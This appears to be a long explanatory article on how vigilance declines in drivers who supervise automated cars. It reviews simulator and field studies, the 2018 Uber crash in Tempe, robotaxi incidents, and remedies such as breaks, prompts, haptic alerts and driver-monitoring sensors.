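Drowsiness can set in much faster than this. In *Drowsiness in conditional automation*, Goncalves, Happee and Bengler (2016) tested 31 people in a simulator. Fifteen of them came in after lunch, having had no coffee that day, and rode along an endless, empty, straight highway with their hands in their laps. Whenever they felt sleepier, they keyed in their level on a seven-level sleepiness scale. They reached level 5 after about 13 minutes on average, although individuals varied widely. The simulator then sounded a tone and handed over control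 with an obstacle about five seconds ahead. The other 16 people faced the same emergency after three minutes of automated driving.

The drowsy drivers intervened about as quickly as the others, after 1.87 seconds on average compared with 1.81. Nobody crashed, and the groups did not differ significantly in how hard they braked or how often they checked their mirrors. But the drowsy drivers swerved much harder, with a peak sideways acceleration averaging about 5.0 meters per second squared (half the acceleration of gravity), compared with 2.6 in the other group. A swerve that violent had no consequences on this empty highway, but in traffic it could put the car into the next lane.

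Only the drowsy group had to come after lunch and skip coffee, so the groups differed in more than time under automation. Goncalves and colleagues also told everyone to watch the road constantly, which Level 3 does not require. Their participants therefore had the tedious monitoring of Level 2, but with a warning to take over, as in Level 3. A driver who was reading or playing a game might have stayed more awake.

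*Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance*, a 2026 master's thesis by Zhao, found a similar difference between reaction speed and control. Zhao estimated fatigue from facial temperature and from radar readings of heartbeat and breathing. Drivers with higher estimates drove more roughly after a takeover, but reaction time was a poor indicator of their fatigue. The correlation between estimated fatigue and roughness was about 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in roughness. This does not prove that fatigue caused the rougher driving, but it is consistent with Goncalves and colleagues' result.

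This split makes sense if an alert can rouse drowsy drivers but they still don't instantly know how far to turn the wheel. Reactions did slow in Saxby and colleagues' experiment, in which a van pulled out without warning after a period of automated driving. Goncalves and colleagues suggest that drivers in earlier studies reacted more slowly because they had driven for longer and had to spot the emergency themselves.

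Pipkorn, by contrast, found that drivers in real cars showed no serious delay and no marked loss of skill after a takeover request. These drivers could feel the car move and knew that a mistake could hurt them. Pipkorn also attributes the milder results to the automation's capabilities, since a request well before the hazard is much easier to handle than one five seconds before it.

Two other studies provide better evidence about drowsiness than about takeovers. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, had 23 people spend 17 minutes in each of three driving modes on a German test track. With Level 3 automation, people rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier on a nine-point scale than when they drove manually. Their alpha waves were also stronger, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of fatigue. The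 difference in sleepiness was modest and the experiment did not include a takeover, but the results suggest that the effect isn't confined to simulators.

The drowsiness was much stronger in a longer simulator drive, reported in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026). After 50 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do, 80 percent of participants had shown signs of sleepiness, and almost half had struggled to stay awake. They were less fatigued when they had a memory task during automated driving. The main findings concern fatigue and bodily changes such as a slower heart rate, so they do not show whether tired drivers take over badly.

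In a related thesis, *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) found that fatigue came in peaks with brief recoveries between them. A driver might therefore handle a takeover request well at one moment and badly a few minutes later. If so, a single takeover at the end of a drive is a rather noisy measure of how ready the driver was.

None of these studies isolates the effect of each extra minute of automation. That would require giving similar people automated drives of different lengths, followed by the same emergency. Other experiments have done this, but their results conflict on whether takeovers get steadily worse as the drive goes on.

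### Feeling aware and being slow

Drivers may not notice that they have become less ready to react. George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney had people cover about six kilometers in a simulator, with and without automation. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that people rated their awareness of the situation higher when the car was driving. Yet they traveled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its turn signal on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

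Six kilometers takes only six minutes at 60 kilometers an hour, so the slower reactions seem to come from being driven rather than from a decline over a long watch. Distance is also an imperfect measure of reaction time because it depends on speed. If the automated car kept its speed where a person would have slowed down before a hazard, some of the extra distance would be due to the car's speed.

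The high ratings may also have some basis. In the billboard experiment described earlier, people noticed and remembered more of their surroundings when they did not have to steer. Nasser's participants may have been right that they were taking in more of the scene, but wrong to assume that this would help them react to a hazard. A driver who makes that mistake has little reason to switch off the automation or take a break.

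The type of emergency also affects a takeover. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) put 38 drivers through six simulated takeovers each. A voice asked them to take control because of either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a crashed car blocking a lane. Before the request, they had no side task, held a conversation or did a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable maneuvers than crashed cars, and the side tasks affected driving less than the type of emergency did.

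Azimi and colleagues conclude that systems that judge a driver's readiness should consider the road as well as the driver. That is reasonable, but the experiment leaves out the step that vigilance affects most. Its main timing measure starts when the driver first touches the pedals or steering wheel and ends when the car has cleared the hazard, so it excludes any delay in noticing or understanding the request. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too coarse to reveal a delay of a few tenths of a second. The side tasks may therefore have slowed people's first reactions without affecting the reported results. The experiment also did not vary how long people had been under automation.

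### The death in Tempe

In a well-documented failure of a supervising driver, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

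The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system. Uber intended the system to do all the driving on a fixed 11.2-mile loop, but a 44-year-old operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene when necessary, which in effect gave her the duty of a Level 2 driver. She had completed three weeks of training and 73 automated trips around the loop, and had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier.

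She was on her second loop of the night, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes without a break. The table lists the events in order, with times measured from impact.

| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before | Approaches at about 45 miles an hour | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 seconds before | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
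| 1.5 seconds before | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; steering around her is no longer possible | Still looking down |
| About 1 second before | Holds back any emergency response | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds before | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
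| 0.02 seconds before | Is traveling at 39 miles an hour | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 seconds after | Is traveling at 37 miles an hour | Brakes |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it did detect an emergency, it waited for a second and then did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the operator if its own limited braking could not prevent a crash.

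The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies feared that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

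The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 195 feet to stop, so the operator would have had to notice the woman about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The woman becomes visible in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably farther than the video shows.

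The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras that could show whether its operators were paying attention but rarely checked the recordings. It had also removed the second operator from each car. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, also contributed.

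### Distraction or a decline in vigilance

This crash may have resulted from distraction, which can begin in the first minute, rather than from a vigilance decrement, which takes longer to develop. The timing is consistent with either, because the operator had spent 19 minutes supervising a car that required no input from her, and most of the decline in laboratory tasks occurs within about that time.

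The gaze recordings suggest that the operator was distracted. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time, nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, when she drove the same stretch of road on her first loop. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, for at most 6.9 seconds at a time. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, having found that she had enough time to sleep on the preceding nights.

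These figures do not show whether she looked down more often as the drive went on. A minute-by-minute count of her glances would help to answer that. But a rising count would show growing distraction rather than a vigilance decrement, because someone looking at a phone will miss a pedestrian however well they can concentrate. Taking away the phone would have removed that distraction but would not have prevented a vigilance decrement, since the Texas Tech students had handed over their phones and still missed more hazards over time.

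The two problems may still have a common origin. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. Unlike a vigilance decrement, complacency can build up over weeks, and 73 trips around the same loop would have allowed plenty of time for that. But on a dull drive, mind wandering and watching a television show are both ways to escape a task that seems to need no attention, and the opportunity-cost model mentioned earlier would predict both.

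Nasser cites another crash, in 2016, in which a Tesla failed to respond to a truck crossing its path and the driver died. According to Downes, the driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. This is weaker evidence about attention than the Tempe recordings, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel. Nasser blames the driver's incomplete understanding of what the system could do. That would be a third explanation, since a driver who is awake and watching the road may still fail to act if they expect the car to brake.

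### Who has to stay alert for the passengers

Passengers in a Level 2 car depend on the driver to catch whatever the automation misses. A front-seat passenger may notice that the driver is looking at a phone, but a driver whose mind has wandered can still look attentive. Passengers also can't brake, and a shouted warning may come too late for the driver to act on it.

Passengers in a Level 3 car need the driver to be awake and able to take over on request, even though the driver does not have to watch the road. If the driver does not respond, a United Nations regulation that Pipkorn describes, written for automated lane keeping at low speeds, requires the car to begin a maneuver that minimizes the risk, such as stopping safely. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins. This works well for roadworks identified in advance, but the maneuver would start too late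 for a ladder that the sensors detect only three seconds ahead.

No one in a driverless taxi has to stay vigilant. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep in one on his way home late at night in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. Falling asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car, where the driver must still monitor the road, could kill everyone on board.

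More people now travel in driverless cars. By August 2026, Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities and kept running into situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In September, Gunn (2026) reported in *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* that two major operators were adding more cities. When one of these cars meets a situation it cannot handle, the person who helps may be in an office far away.

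Help from remote operators can also go wrong. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped behind a school bus earlier in the year. After a human operator in Michigan assisted it, the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses during the 2025 school year.

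Waymo said it had completed a software fix by November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents regulators are now examining happened after that date. On November 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a new investigation covering 2,895 of the company's cars. The agency has not yet established why the violations continued.

The mistake in the Austin case probably came from misunderstanding the scene or deciding wrongly what to do, rather than from a lapse in vigilance, because the car had already stopped and a person was already involved. A remote operator who only answers requests is in much the same position as a Level 3 driver, with the added difficulty of judging the scene from a distance.

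The risk of a vigilance decrement would be greater for remote staff watching video from many cars for problems that the cars did not report. Their job would be closer to the radar watch that Mackworth studied than to driving. Laboratory results on monitoring several displays at once are mixed, but even where performance barely declined, people missed many signals. Similar misses by remote staff would be a problem for a passenger asleep in the back seat.

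## What can keep a supervising driver attentive

Researchers and carmakers have tried refreshing the driver, changing the supervision task, and checking that the driver is doing it. They have mostly measured sleepiness, glances and hands on the wheel and rarely counted missed hazards, so it is often unclear whether a remedy would have helped the drivers studied at Texas Tech.

### Rest breaks

Every account of the decline predicts that rest can help, but they differ on how much is needed. In the invented example of the overload account, a driver recovers ten units of attention a minute and uses one on each stopped car. Fifteen minutes off the road would restore 150 units. The driver would use them up in under eight minutes at 30 cars a minute, and in half an hour at 15 cars a minute. If the driver's attention has only wandered, a much shorter interruption should be enough.

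Longer breaks appear to help performance more than short ones, but the benefit can fade. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people responded faster immediately after a 15-minute break in the middle of a long task, whether they had rested or exercised. By the end of the session, those who had rested no longer showed a significant benefit. An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant effect of a five-minute rest. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they reduced fatigue but did not improve performance on cognitively demanding tasks. A driver might therefore feel fresher after a quick coffee stop but still miss as many hazards.

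Air traffic controllers also have to watch for long periods. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of their working schedules, concludes that they need a break every two hours, but it cites two studies in which attention improved only for the first half-hour after a break. In laboratory tasks, detection declines and then levels off well within two hours, so someone on that schedule could spend most of each watch at the lower level. A 15-minute rest after every half-hour would fit the experiments better, but it would add an hour and three-quarters to a four-hour drive.

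None of these studies tested supervising drivers. The effects of short breaks are also hard to measure with a vigilance task. As *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* explains, people respond so rarely in these tasks that the measurements are less reliable than those from a fast-paced test.

### Questions, quizzes and notifications

A small side task should help an underloaded driver and harm an overloaded one. Easy spoken questions reduced misses in Mishler and Chen's experiment, but only when the questions were unrelated to the road. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Drivers supervised a partially automated car in a simulator and were free to do other things. Answering prompts about driving improved their monitoring and their takeovers.

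The two results are compatible if the drivers were attending to different things at the start. Mishler and Chen's participants were already watching the road, so being asked about it would help them less than it would help a driver who has picked up a phone.

In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues tested two other side tasks on 56 BMW employees, who each took two rides in a simulated Level 3 car. On one ride they watched a tablet for the letter p among similar letters, and on the other they answered quiz questions. They became sleepier over 25 minutes of the letter task but not during the quiz. The car then returned control to them because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure, and their takeovers did not differ significantly between the two tasks. A tablet quiz would be no use at Level 2, because the driver would be looking at the tablet instead of the road.

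A driver can hold a conversation while watching the road. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) reports a trial of a conversational agent, built on a large language model, in a real Level 3 prototype. It also describes an earlier simulator experiment in which a co-driver and a game-like system each delayed the onset of fatigue. Less fatigue is encouraging, but it does not show that the driver would notice a hazard such as a ladder on the road.

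Notifications on the car's screen are side tasks that were not designed to keep drivers attentive. In *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles*, Proskurin and Greenlee (2025) proposed an experiment at Texas Tech on push notifications from the driving console. Participants would look for road hazards in a partially automated car, with secondary tasks in every condition except the control. Proskurin and Greenlee predicted that the secondary tasks would lower vigilance and slow reactions. A three-page conference paper on push notifications, *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2025), followed in August.

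Their prediction fits the overload account, since drivers need their eyes both to read a message and to search for hazards. On the underload account, an occasional notification might help by breaking the monotony. Both effects could occur, with drivers missing more hazards while they read and fewer in the minutes afterwards. An average over the whole drive would hide this, so it would be useful to compare hit rates just after a notification with those a few minutes later.

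### Less automation, in shorter stretches

Eliminating the job of supervising is the only remedy that every account predicts will work. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, describe a study in which Banks and colleagues watched people use Tesla's Autopilot and argued that a person should either drive or have no part in driving. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies in the 2019 survey recommended avoiding supervision altogether.

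A milder option is to return control to the driver at intervals. If monotony causes the decline, steering for a while should restore attention, whereas an overloaded driver would get a different task but no rest. According to the 2019 survey, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people monitored automation better after temporarily taking back control, which favors the underload account. Scallen, Hancock and Duley alternated manual and automated control in cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that shorter cycles improved performance but increased workload.

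The timing of the handover also matters. Merat and colleagues compared returning control on a fixed schedule with returning it after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers controlled the car better on the fixed schedule. This is unsurprising, because the other method returns control when drivers are least ready for it.

A fixed schedule would also limit how long each automated stretch lasts. According to *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, simulator studies suggest that drivers respond more slowly and make rougher avoidance maneuvers after longer stretches. Nobody knew whether this held for real driving, so the researchers set out to test it with 17 people on a test track.

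Limiting where automation works may have mixed effects. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, note that most Level 2 systems are meant mainly for limited-access highways, which have clear lane markings and steady traffic. These roads are the easiest for the software but give the supervising driver the least to do. Confining automation to them should reduce failures, but if underload is the problem, it should also make it harder for drivers to stay alert for the failures that remain.

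Cabrall (2020) proposes reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the automation acts as a backup when the person is distracted. Software does not get bored when it monitors for a long time. The 2019 survey describes a simulator test by Janssen in which people kept their lane better with automation as a backup than when control alternated between them and the car. The drawback is that the person still has to drive, and people presumably buy these systems to drive less.

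### Devices that point out hazards

If monitoring exhausts visual attention, a signal through another sense should help without adding much load. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested this with 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University. The participants monitored either a simulated automated car or a drone. They used camera views on three large monitors, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from with the monitors off, or both the views and the vest.

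In each trial, the vehicle traveled by itself for about ten seconds. A tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles converged on the participant's vehicle. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, with no time limit, and reported how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they came. They then rated their own awareness and workload. The awareness score is the sum of their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, minus their ratings of how demanding the situation was.

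| What participants had | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Overall, awareness was significantly higher when people used the vest, with or without the monitors, than when they used only the monitors. Workload did not differ significantly among the three setups, although 18 people are too few to rule out a small increase. People had lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the car.

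We can learn little about vigilance from these results. The tone signalled every hazard, so nobody had to stay alert for one, and the trials were far too short for vigilance to decline. The scores also measure only how aware participants felt. Wang and colleagues did not analyze whether participants' reports of the hazards were correct, and drivers in other experiments have felt more aware while reacting more slowly.

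Any such device in a Level 2 car has a more basic limitation. The vest can vibrate only for hazards the system has detected, but the driver is there to catch the ones it misses, such as the ladder. A driver who comes to rely on the vibrations might even search the road less carefully.

An alert could be useful even if it only brings the driver's eyes back to the road. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual side tasks of various lengths before a road scene appeared, then pressed a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. So a driver who looks up in time may do well even after a long distraction, if the hazard is already in plain view.

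### Hands on the wheel

Most Level 2 cars monitor drivers and warn them when they seem disengaged. If a driver's attention has wandered, an alert should bring it back, as a telephone message did for Mackworth's observers, but it should help an exhausted driver less. The prospect of losing the automation could also give drivers a reason to keep watching, which the opportunity-cost model predicts would help.

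The study by Mueller and colleagues shows how drivers adapt to these checks. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded them. Autopilot checked that their hands were on the wheel by measuring the turning force they applied. When it detected too little, a silent message on the central screen told the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added a tone after at most about 15 seconds, and later two tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

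The drivers received 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, or about one every three miles. In the table, "silent alerts" ended at the first stage, and "escalated alerts", which include the lockouts, went further. The rates are estimates that allow for differences between drivers.

| Week | Silent alerts | Per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts | Per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
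| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned the alert sequence and used the gaps in it. By the fourth week, they triggered more alerts but usually stopped them before the alerts escalated. Around the silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving also rose by nine points, and drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

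Long lapses became rarer, which Mueller and colleagues see as encouraging evidence that safeguards can shape behavior. But the drivers mainly learned how to satisfy the sensor. The fall in lockouts is also weak evidence about drivers in general, because only four drivers had any and one of them had 12 of the 16.

The sensor did not even reliably detect whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half of the silent alerts that the researchers could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, presumably without turning it enough. Drivers stopped an alert 126 times by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77 percent of the time just before a silent alert but only 56 percent during it.

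The researchers analyzed behavior only around the alerts, so their figures do not show how attentive the drivers were over whole trips. They also did not measure whether drivers missed hazards.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 drivers near Boston who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system also steered, controlled speed and used a torque sensor to check that drivers had their hands on the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the percentage of highway time that drivers spent using their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as a phone, the car's controls or a snack.

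| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist (first half, second half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 18.0, 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and later more distracted. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. The steep rise in group B calls for caution, because it comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use among ten people. They were distracted for a quarter of that time, or nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming, so a couple of meals eaten on the way to work could explain the rise.

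*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that group C became distracted sooner because its drivers spent so much time on roads where the system worked well. The groups' training also differed, emphasizing the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. If training explains the result, a more cautious introduction to the system would be an easy remedy, but the groups also differed in software and mileage.

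The average trip included only 13 minutes of highway driving, and the change took place over weeks, so none of this is a vigilance decrement in the usual sense. It looks more like complacency, which a rest break would not fix.

### What a camera can confirm

A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect much of the behavior that a torque sensor misses, such as closed eyes or looking at a phone instead of the road. The operator in the Tempe crash spent a third of the trip looking down, so a gaze alert could have sounded many times before the collision. Carmakers were slow to use cameras this way. Of the seven carmakers' systems that Cabrall and colleagues compared in about 2017, only Cadillac's used a camera to judge attention. The Teslas in the month-long study had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them for this.

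But a driver whose mind has wandered can look straight at the ladder without noticing it, and the camera would record the same thing if the driver had noticed. As Mueller and colleagues note, no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

To confirm that the driver has noticed a hazard, the car would have to compare the driver's response with the hazard. It would then have to detect the hazard itself, in which case it could brake without the driver. A camera can measure drowsiness from the eyelids, but this too is an imperfect guide to performance. Jarosch and colleagues' participants closed their eyes for more of the time during the letter task than during the quiz, but took over about equally well in both conditions.

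Requiring regular responses does not solve the problem either. Railways have long required train drivers to operate a pedal or acknowledge a signal to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites research showing that drivers can learn to do this automatically and keep doing it correctly when their vigilance has fallen.

### Guidance, ratings and time on task

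In 2024, Mueller and colleagues described the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2016 guidance on the design of driver assistance displays and controls as almost a decade out of date. The agency was then running a multiyear study of the safeguards in cars on sale. That same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the nonprofit research group that funded Mueller and colleagues' analysis, introduced ratings for these safeguards to encourage carmakers to improve them.

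Safeguards of this kind respond to what the driver is doing, such as letting go of the wheel or looking away. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these safeguards could also use how often a driver has triggered alerts during a trip, how far those alerts escalated, and what the driver did afterwards. They do not suggest tracking how long the driver has been supervising. A timer would be much simpler than a gaze camera, and it could prompt a break or a spell of manual driving for someone who has kept their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road for an hour. It would have to act early, because detection declines fastest at the start of a monitoring period.
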